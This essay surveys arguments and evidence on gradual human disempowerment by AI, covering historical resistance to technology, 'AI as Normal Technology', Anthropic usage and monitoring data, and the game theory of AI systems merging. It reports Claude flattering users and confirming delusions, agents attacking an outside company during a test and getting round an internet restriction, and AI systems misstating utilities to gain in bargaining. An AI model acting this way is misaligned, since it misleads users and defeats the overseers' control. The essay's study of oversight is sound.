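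Not all of these mechanisms would slow the loss of influence. Lock-in could preserve a bad arrangement as easily as a good one, and attachment to AI would probably speed up the loss. Together, the mechanisms make a smooth decline into powerlessness less likely without making a good outcome more likely. Jedlička accepts that some paths still end in disempowerment, and that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

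### A break that comes before the machines

"Singularity" usually means the moment when AI advances so fast that society changes beyond recognition. Jedlička argues that a "social singularity" could come before the technical one. He means a break in social life that people cause because they expect advanced AI. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest alone doesn't qualify.

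Suppose a large country elected a government that promised to close its data centres because voters believed that machines were about to take every job. That would be a social singularity even if the belief was wrong. It might prevent advanced AI or just move the work to another country. Jedlička also allows for a failed revolt that leaves the existing order stronger.

The idea of a social singularity is useful because it directs attention to the years before any technical threshold, but it is harder to use for prediction. The theory is consistent with a backlash and also with ten years of calm, since a backlash could still be building. Jedlička does not say what conditions would produce a social singularity, and he says that social upheavals are notoriously difficult to foresee, even for their participants.

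### What the machine-breakers achieved

In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines that they blamed for low pay and lost work. In response, Parliament made the destruction of knitting frames a capital offence and the government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, while the textile industry went on mechanising.

The Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834 had somewhat more effect. Farm labourers destroyed threshing machines, which had taken much of their winter work. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history of the riots Jedlička cites, concluded that the machines did not return on their old scale. But English farming eventually mechanised too.

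These episodes show, as Jedlička argues, that disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, though he concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. They are evidence against a scenario in which nobody objects, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that the objections fail, as the Luddites' did. A delay of some years, like the one the farm labourers won, would be valuable if people used the time to change the law, but it wouldn't stop the process by itself.

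The railway "gauge war" was a different kind of dispute, over the distance between the rails. British companies had built lines with incompatible gauges, so trains could not run from one network to another. The Gauge Act of 1846 settled the dispute in favour of the narrower gauge, which far more track already used. The United States had more than twenty gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make the same narrower gauge standard there.

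Jedlička takes this as proof that a single political decision can steer a whole industry. It can, but everyone in the gauge war wanted railways. The case shows that governments can choose between versions of a technology, which is easier than deciding whether to have it at all. Reversing the choice would also have been expensive, since changing the gauge later would have meant relaying thousands of miles of track. If AI systems ran most of the economy, similar lock-in would make it harder for people to take the work back.

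Jedlička also discusses weapons, borrowing the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door, which people can decide whether to walk through. Humanity as a whole has that choice, but an army has much less choice once its enemy has adopted the technology. He also mentions the printing press, which spread the ideas of the Reformation and plausibly contributed to the long conflicts that followed, including the Thirty Years' War. Europe did adapt to printing, but that did not spare the people who lived through those wars.

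### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also look to history, but mainly for evidence of how slowly societies take up new machines. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, not that it is unimportant.

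"AI as Normal Technology" divides the spread of a technology into four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and organisations rearrange themselves around them. Each step has its own speed limit. Factories had electric motors for decades before they became much more productive, because the large gains came only when owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how people worked. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits still hardly showed in the productivity statistics.

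Adoption is even slower when mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results depended partly on doctors having already noticed the illness. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this to keep hospitals and regulators cautious about new systems.

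However, slow adoption is a better objection to predictions of a sudden takeover than to predictions of a gradual one. If companies need forty years to reorganise around AI, people could still lose most of their influence in that time, and the delay would help them only if they used it to protect themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need their other argument, about control. They think intelligence matters less than power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They want to keep AI systems from gaining power, whereas those who fear superintelligence usually assume that a capable enough system will gain it, and they try to give that system the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor propose limiting each system's access to what its task requires, having auditors inspect it, shutting it down automatically when it crosses a safety limit, and making its actions reversible. They expect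 this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work.

They reject one popular safeguard, having a person approve every decision. They argue that in most settings the person would end up approving decisions without properly checking them, or a less careful competitor would win. Kulveit and colleagues make a very similar argument about competition. The two groups disagree about whether less burdensome supervision would survive the same pressure.

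Narayanan and Kapoor think societies would often resist losing control of AI, because badly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a strong reputation for safety, did well. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media went differently. TikTok pushed its rivals towards feeds driven by recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond. It's usually clear when a car has caused a crash, while researchers still argue about what social media does to its users.

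A gradual loss of influence looks more like social media than like a car crash, since no single event would lead a company to lose its licence. The essay also leaves out military AI as too different to cover. That is a large gap, because the case for irreversible loss depends heavily on automated military forces.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, slow harms such as inequality, the concentration of power, mass surveillance and the weakening of democracy deserve more attention than a machine takeover. They consider these harms very serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They are much more doubtful about catastrophes from misaligned AI, since a system that took instructions too literally would fail at minor jobs before anyone gave it an important one.

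### How the argument has developed

In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor summarized their core thesis as the claim that AI has its effects when people deploy it, so people can influence what it does at many points. They added in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. They thought researchers were nowhere close to that.

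The guide also answered Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very fast. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that there was no reason for evolution to have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had meant people with good data and simple software, who they said can already predict nearly everything that can be predicted. Both points can be true. Forecasting contests can test the prediction, but they would show much less about whether a forecaster with an AI tool would remain in charge of it.

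In 2026, both authors defended the view again and stated its limits more clearly. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their account of jobs but not their confidence about safety. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they conceded that a criminal doesn't have to wait for a slow organisation to adopt AI. Their answer is resilience, which means strengthening likely targets, such as hospital computers and the companies that make DNA to order. They prefer this to government restrictions on which models companies may release, partly because openly available models follow the best ones within months. But they acknowledge that governments have done too little to build this resilience, so it can't yet count as a reason for confidence.

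In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference speech in July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement caused a discontinuity. Even then, he argued, no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. People now dispute whether this exception has begun. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The month before, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of essays, *At a glance*, included an entry called "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". The two statements are compatible, because AI could speed up much of the routine work without choosing good research questions.

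Critics have mostly attacked the word "normal". In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Yascha Mounk told Narayanan that a change on the scale of electricity still seemed fairly abnormal to him. *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), Audrey Watters's talk for a series on AI in education, objected to the word as rhetoric. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the essay was popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain why people read the essay, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is correct.

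Two other replies go further. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a forum post, pointed out that Narayanan himself seemed to describe a future in which chief executives leave most big decisions to AI. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argued that the dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything a person can, including managing other AI systems. He has seen no reason why it couldn't. If he is right, people could lose the work of supervising AI too. Slow adoption would delay this, but the history of electricity doesn't help predict whether people would keep that work, because electric motors could not manage factories.

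### What the literature leaves out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, checked whether academic work on existential risk from AI explains how society would get from the present to such a catastrophe. They searched two large scholarly databases in September 2024, found 188 publications, and kept 81 after reading and discussion. They asked how each one defined AI, how it dealt with time and probability, and which material and social conditions it assumed.

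Almost none of the papers discussed the conditions under which AI would become more capable, such as who would pay for it, where the chips would come from, and what governments would do in the meantime. The few exceptions included work by the philosopher David Thorstad on physical and economic limits to growth in AI. The reviewers also found many exact-looking probabilities, and they warn that such numbers can make guesses seem more reliable than they are.

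This supports Jedlička's complaint that writers leave society out, but it has little bearing on *Gradual Disempowerment*, which appeared four months after the search and is largely about economies and governments. The review also covered only peer-reviewed work, while much of this debate takes place on blogs and forums. Leaving out a premise weakens an argument but doesn't make its conclusion false. Optimists should state their premises too, including which regulator will act, with what powers, and before what date.

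### The pauses and politics of 2026

Events in 2026 provide some evidence about who steps in when AI goes wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

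OpenAI paused more work in September, after an agent in training got round a restriction on internet access. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company also shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These pauses are the kind of check that Jedlička says the gradual scenarios lack. They are not a social singularity, since the companies were mostly reacting to past events. Amodei's essay comes closer to one because it concerns what AI may do next. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for global cooperation. Employees raised the same concern in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*.

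The pauses also partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, because people noticed a problem and stopped the system. But the July attack reached an outside company during a test, which fits poorly with the theory that AI causes harm when people deploy it. A company can also suspend a training run without much disruption to anyone else. Switching off a system that already ran payrolls, power stations and hospitals would be far harder, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether people could take back decisions after coming to depend on AI.

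Competition limited how far the companies would go. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Kulveit and colleagues describe this sort of pressure, and it explains why Amodei asked for coordination.

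On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which nobody can enforce in court. The same day he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press report *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments to regulate where markets fail, but here the government asked the companies to regulate themselves.

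Other governments took different paths, as Jedlička would expect. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay doesn't quite fit his picture of Europe as the cautious region. China introduced rules for human-like AI services in July, and the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (July 2026) that two of the country's largest technology companies would withdraw such products. At least one state is therefore willing to limit attachment to AI before it becomes widespread.

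### When the people who resist can be replaced

The Luddites lost, but British workers later won trade unions, shorter hours and the vote. This is the most hopeful part of the comparison with the industrial revolution, but also the part that applies least well to AI. The mills that no longer needed handloom weavers still needed thousands of people to run the machines, and those people could strike. AI might do the new jobs too, which would leave workers with less power to strike.

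The screenwriters of 2023 had leverage because studios still needed their scripts. Jedlička points out that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than earlier generations. That helps them only while employers need their skills. People have the strongest reason to protest after they have lost their jobs, when they have much less to bargain with. They would still have votes, courts and public sympathy, but no historical case shows how well those work alone.

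History is a better guide to other parts of the question. It suggests that people will notice and object, that organisations will take longer to change than engineers expect, and that unrest may start with little warning. It can't show that things usually turn out well. Jedlička himself warns of survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only by those who survived it.

For the same reason, the early reactions he describes could matter more than larger ones later. A union can negotiate better rules on AI while its members are still hard to replace, and a legislature can more easily limit automated policing while police officers are still human.

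## What records of AI use show about human dependence

If people are already losing influence to AI, records of how they use it should contain some sign of that loss. But most of these records measure use, which is very different from loss of control. An accountant who has software draft her letters is using it. If she can't get through a working day without it, she relies on it. She has lost control only if she tries to take the work back, or to change how the software does it, and either fails or is ruined by the attempt.

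### Judgement handed over in conversation

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) was the first large study of how AI affects people's control over their own lives. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, using records from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Two of the paper's four authors gave Anthropic as their affiliation.

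They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has false beliefs about her situation, makes value judgements that aren't really her own, or acts against her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, press her to rank jobs above wildlife when that isn't her own view, or draft a public comment that misstates her view.

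A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly counted potential rather than actual disempowerment. They rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" on each of the three dangers. A conversation counted as severe if Claude confirmed a delusion or the user systematically left moral questions to Claude.

To protect users' privacy, AI models rated the conversations. One version of Claude screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a more capable version rated the rest. In a check against human raters, over 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. With only four levels, this is a lenient test, because a "severe" rating counts as agreement even if the human chose "moderate". This matters because the study's main figures are about severe cases.

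Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, Sharma and colleagues calculate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* puts the rate for a severe risk of distorting the user's actions at about one in 6,000. The risk also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

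In some of the severe cases, Claude agreed with users who thought that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them, and treated technical glitches as proof. In others, users had Claude write every message to a romantic interest, choose the emojis and decide how many hours to wait before sending it. Claude agreed too readily with what users already believed more often than it made things up, which it seldom did. Users returned for more agreement. Researchers call this tendency to flatter or agree at the expense of accuracy "sycophancy".

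The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had ended relationships because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others had sent messages written by Claude and regretted it almost immediately. The true rates are probably higher, since few people who regret taking a chatbot's advice return to report it.

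In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users gave poor ratings to conversations in which they regretted an action, but above-average ratings to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. This weakens the hope that people who are gradually losing influence will notice and object, at least when the conversation is agreeable.

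The share of rated conversations with these warning signs rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. A shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain the increase, because the rates also rose within those topics. But people who rate conversations aren't typical users. As Claude makes fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people may leave ratings to complain about them, and personal conversations would then make up a larger share of those rated.

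Sharma and colleagues tested whether training models to produce answers that people like could make the problem worse. They used a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training according to what people would prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each. Selecting the highest-scoring answers didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common, so this kind of training neither strongly encouraged dependence nor corrected the problem.

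The study measures something different from the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*. A person can see the world accurately, follow her own values and still lose her job and her influence over what the economy produces. Sharma and colleagues suggest the two are connected because people working with AI may outcompete those working alone. If the work people do with AI doesn't reflect their values, a growing share of important work will drift away from human values. This could happen, but a week of consumer conversations isn't evidence that it has.

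It would also help to know how often human advisers do the same things. Friends take sides in break-ups, label people they've never met as narcissists, and tell people what to text. Someone who would otherwise have asked a friend like that may be no worse off asking Claude.

### Code and research inside Anthropic

AI companies have delegated far more work to AI than most of their customers have. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its system for attributing code has gaps, and some of the remaining lines were also produced automatically. But the number of lines is weak evidence of who is in charge, because one person may decide what ten thousand lines are for by writing a single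 sentence.

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would with no AI. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat smaller. Redwood Research is more doubtful in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, noting that people may use AI for low-value tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done.

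Another review found weaknesses in Anthropic's evidence about itself. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, examined the company's February report on the risk from automated AI research and recommended that Anthropic's staff surveys use a bigger sample and different framing. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that this risk was very low if it had had only the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

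In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" when it does most of a task from start to finish on a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported that Claude leads 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at least at the next level down, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

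The 26% is therefore work that people now supervise rather than direct. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human work in general to shift in the same way. Whether people stay in control depends on how well they supervise.

At any given time in August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks all of their actions before they take effect. Raj reported that it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions Anthropic analysed. The monitoring system also flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for review, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

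People probably couldn't supervise 30,000 agents without such a system. But their control then depends on software choosing the right 50 transcripts, and they might not find out if it chose badly. Code review is also coming to depend on software. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before anyone merges them, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. Companies have a strong incentive to remove such bottlenecks, even though human reviewers are there to catch mistakes.

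Staff still make most of the decisions. In April 2026, agents running on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety and did far better than two human researchers had done in about a week of work, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Anthropic has tested Claude's research judgement more directly, using records of real work. It asked Claude what it would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model in April 2026 made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about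 20% of the time. Claude might be useful as a second opinion, but on these figures a company that let it overrule its researchers would lose many good decisions.

Some employees described a less measurable change. One had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are anecdotes, but they matter here because people have difficulty correcting work they no longer understand.

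All these figures come from Anthropic, which is measuring its own product and benefits if Claude looks capable. The figures also draw attention to a danger that Anthropic would have to answer for, so its incentives are mixed. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on automated AI research is "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its own staff's. Their findings would be better evidence than another index from Anthropic.

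### Interrupting an agent

The closest thing to data on taking work back comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.)

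People who approve fewer steps but interrupt more often seem to be supervising competently. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a person who has to approve everything soon stops checking properly, this is also the pattern one would hope to see.

Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because there was less need, but they may also have been paying less attention, which the figures can't rule out. A company could check whether attention was declining by secretly planting errors in an agent's work, counting how many its staff caught, and repeating the test a year later.

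In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). In another 7%, they had received enough help to continue without Claude, and in a further 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, so users took the work back in about one in seven interruptions. Most interruptions had nothing to do with an agent out of control, but the data have no category for people who tried to stop the agent and couldn't.

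Anthropic can observe less of how Claude is used when businesses build their own products on it. It sampled almost a million actions by these businesses' agents, such as running a program or sending an email, and had Claude classify them. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

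The 0.8% figure is reassuring about single mistakes, but it doesn't measure dependence. A company may be able to undo each of ten thousand changes to its payroll software and still be unable to return to its old way of paying people, because the staff who knew how have left.

### Firms, jobs and wages

Outside AI companies, businesses hand over whole tasks more often than individuals do. In its Economic Index report of September 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of business use through its programming interface was automation, meaning Claude did the task with little back-and-forth. On the Claude website, the figure was about 50%. By January 2026, collaboration made up just over half of website conversations, according to Anthropic's next report, while automation still dominated business use. Individuals, at least, don't seem to be moving steadily from working with Claude to handing tasks over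 to it.

The gap between businesses and individuals is also partly due to the product, since companies use a programming interface to run software without somebody typing. The 77% therefore describes firms that had already decided to automate something. It does not show how much of their work they automated or whether anyone lost influence as a result.

In US Census Bureau surveys of businesses in general, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. At that rate, half of all firms would be using it in a little under five years, but technologies rarely spread at a constant rate, so this only illustrates the present speed. The slow increase fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how organisations adopt new machines. However, a firm where one person asks a chatbot for slogans counts the same as one that has replaced its accounts department with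 AI, so the surveys could miss a large increase in dependence among firms that already use it.

Employment data should be more informative, because Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on employers needing fewer people. Economists at Stanford found signs of weaker employment among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, but other studies have found no such effect. One difficulty is deciding which jobs are exposed. Anthropic found that estimates of exposure change when they account for how often Claude succeeds at each task. Claude does well at large parts of some jobs, such as data entry, but fails more often on longer tasks. A measure that ignores those failures could count a job as exposed even though AI can't do the hard parts.

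Even if young workers are losing out, that would not by itself mean that people in general are losing control. Employers could hire juniors again next year. It would matter more if they didn't, because today's juniors are the people who could check an AI system's work in fifteen years, or do the work without it.

Labour's share of national income would test the economic part of the argument more directly. A small fall from the usual 60% or so in the United States would be weak evidence, since recessions, changes in industry and the way statisticians treat the self-employed also affect it. If the argument is right, the fall should be large, lasting and steepest in the industries that use the most AI. Even then, household spending would matter as much as wages, because income from shares or government payments could make up for lost pay.

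### Skills, writing and opinions

A person can lose a skill without losing any control over her life. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigating by the stars, which most people gave up without regret once they had satellite navigation. In their view, losing a skill is disempowering only if a person needs it to see the world accurately, judge what matters or act on her values.

That definition is sensible for a single conversation, but it overlooks how losing skills over time can weaken people's control. Sailors who can't navigate by the stars are fine until the satellite signal fails. The skills people no longer use in ordinary life may be the ones they would need to take work back from a machine. An engineer who stops writing code and only reviews it has no immediate problem, but she may slowly get worse at reviewing.

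Records of use can't show whether this is happening, because they record what people did with AI and not what they could do without it. Sharma and colleagues also analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't track users over time. They did find people who seemed unable to cope alone, including some who asked whether to eat or shower first. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, other support was missing or the user had rejected it. Many of those people may have been struggling before they used the chatbot. A proper test would assign some people to work with AI and others to work without it, then compare how well both groups perform without it.

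It is also hard to tell from these records whether AI makes people's writing and opinions more alike. When many users send messages exactly as Claude wrote them, those messages all have the same writer. Whether different models produce similar text is a separate question. To find out whether people are becoming more alike, researchers would need to compare what the same people write unaided before and after they start using AI.

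The evidence doesn't clearly show that AI use makes people's opinions more uniform. In many of the conversations that the researchers flagged, users asked whether they or somebody else had behaved badly, and seldom argued with the answer. Opinions might converge if Claude gave everyone the same moral verdicts, but the most common way it risked distorting users' view of reality was by agreeing with them. An assistant that tells each partner in a quarrelling couple that they are right will leave the two further apart.

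### Counting failed reversals

None of these records shows people trying to take a task back from AI and failing. That is some evidence that loss of control isn't widespread among the users they cover, but hardly anyone has looked for such failures. For example, conversation logs wouldn't show that a hospital had tried to go back to scheduling its own staff and given up.

To measure loss of control, researchers would have to record attempts to take back work delegated to AI, including how many succeeded, how long they took and how much they cost. If the cost of taking back the same kind of work rose every year, that would be a warning even if every attempt succeeded. Firms and public agencies could also run drills, as they do for power cuts, by doing an important task without AI for a few days. A drill would show whether the remaining staff still know how to do the work, which they may not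 be able to judge from memory.

AI companies could already collect some of this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that they track, among other things, how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems subvert human control. Tracking researchers' time could show people spending less of it on making decisions and more on approving them. Tracking subversion comes closest to direct evidence, because an agent that gets around an instruction has defeated an attempt at control, even if briefly.

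Outside researchers would also need better access. Anthropic says they can use analyses that AI companies publish, which often address questions the companies chose, or public datasets, which overrepresent casual use. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage data. But even complete access to an AI company's logs would miss most of the important cases, because customers who tried to stop using the product and couldn't would usually run into trouble in their own offices.

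## The arguments that separate AI systems would combine into one

Tens of thousands of AI agents can work at the same time for one company, as they do at Anthropic, without becoming one agent. People who expect AI systems to become one have made two arguments. The first, which is mainly about goals, is that systems with different goals would agree to merge because each would gain from it. The second, which is mainly about abilities, is that a network of systems could become so capable and closely connected that it amounted to a single intelligence, without any agreement.

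### Trade or merge

In *trade or merge?*, a short message to a mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared AI systems with companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger removes some of these problems, but in a bigger company the owners have more trouble getting staff to work for the company and not for themselves.

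Dai thought AI systems could avoid the second kind of cost. Two systems would build a third that tried to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then give it all their information and assets. They would need to check its goal only once, while building it. Afterwards neither could break the agreement, because neither would exist as a separate party. He wrote that, if this is right, any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

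Some minds might be unable to merge in this way but able to rewrite their own goals. A group of them could adopt the same combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that nobody cheated. Dai noticed that this process might stop early, because once only two groups were left, there would be nobody to act as the third party.

### A worked example

Suppose two AI systems compete for the same 100 units of computing power. Each values x units at √x, so more is always better, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. If they go to war, the fighting destroys 40 units and each has an even chance of winning the remaining 60. War is then worth ½ × √60, or about 3.87, to each system. This equals √15, the value of a guaranteed 15 units, so any split that gives each system more than 15 units is better for both than war.

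If they merge, the new system spends x units on what A wanted and the rest on what B wanted. It chooses x to maximise

w√x + (1 − w)√(100 − x),

where w is the weight on A's goals. The best choice is the point at which one more unit would add equally to the total on either side. That happens when x/(100 − x) = (w/(1 − w))².

| Weight on A's goals | Units for A's goals | Units for B's goals | Value to A | Value to B |
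|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 94 | 2.43 | 9.70 |
| 0.3 | 16 | 84 | 3.94 | 9.19 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| 0.6 | 69 | 31 | 8.32 | 5.55 |
| War | – | – | 3.87 | 3.87 |

Both systems prefer merging to war if the weight on A's goals is between about 0.3 and 0.7. At 0.2, A would rather fight. Within the acceptable range, small changes in the weights move a lot of resources. Raising A's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 takes 19 units away from B's goals. The two systems would therefore bargain over the weights, and they would have just as much to disagree about as if they were dividing the units directly.

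An ordinary treaty to split the units equally would also give each side 7.07, but merging has the advantage that nobody can break the deal later. For example, A and B could toss a coin for all 100 units, which would be worth 5 to each side and therefore better than war. But the loser would have nothing and could still start a war with an even chance of winning it. Both sides know beforehand that the toss won't settle the dispute unless something binds the loser to the result.

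### Whether AI systems have goals they could combine

Today's AI models have no explicit utility function. Any preferences they have come from billions of numbers in a neural network, and the same model can give different answers when someone rewords the question, so it is unclear what two such systems would average.

Defenders of the argument reply that the systems would not need to write their goals down. Two systems could find the parts of their networks that rate outcomes and build a successor to maximise the average of the two ratings. A system whose goals could not be separated from the rest of its network might lose out to systems with separable goals, which could gain by merging. This reply assumes that systems with separable goals would be nearly as capable as the others, which nobody has shown.

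A broader reply, which doesn't involve utility functions, is that engineers can try out many more kinds of mind than evolution has. Systems that coordinate well would have an advantage, so sooner or later some very good coordinators should appear and spread. But cheating can also be an advantage. Animals that benefit from cooperation without contributing often do well, which is why cooperation does not spread in nature just because it would help the group. Cooperation is reliably advantageous only if something makes it mutual, so AI systems would still need a way to enforce agreements.

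The even splits in the example also depend on the square root. If each system valued every unit equally, a merged system with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would spend all 100 units on A's goals and none on B's. The two could avoid this by agreeing to merge first and then let a lottery set the weights. Each would then have an even chance of getting everything, which is worth 50 units on average, compared with 30 from war.

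### Misreporting and bargaining

The numbers in a utility function have no natural scale. If A doubled every number in its function, it would make the same choices when acting alone. But a merged system that gave the two functions equal weight would now spend 80 units on A's goals and 20 on B's. Each side therefore has a reason to claim that it cares intensely about its goals.

Under some bargaining rules, the result doesn't depend on the scale. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. In the example, his rule gives 50 units to each, and doubling A's numbers doesn't change the split. A could still gain by lying about how much it fears a gamble. If it pretended to value every unit equally, war would seem less bad for it, and Nash's rule would give it about 60 units.

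Unlike human negotiators, AI systems might be able to inspect each other's code instead of relying on each other's claims. But they would have to be able to read goals from a neural network, and each would have to let a rival study everything about it, including its weaknesses, before they had a deal.

Honest systems could also disagree about the facts. Dai added that the merged system would need to combine their beliefs as well as their goals. But if A is confident that a new chip design will work and B is confident that it won't, both may prefer betting on the outcome to averaging their beliefs. Each would accept a deal that gives more weight to the goals of whichever system turns out to be right. After many such bets, the merged system might give almost no weight to the goals of the worse predictor.

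Bargaining can fail even when both sides would gain from a deal. If A and B each swear to fight unless they get at least 60 units, and neither backs down, they will fight. Overconfidence can also rule out a deal. If each believed it had an 80% chance of winning the war, each would want at least 38 units, and they could still agree. At 95%, each would want at least 54, and there aren't enough units for both. Systems that were better than people at predicting who would win should have fewer wars caused by overconfidence.

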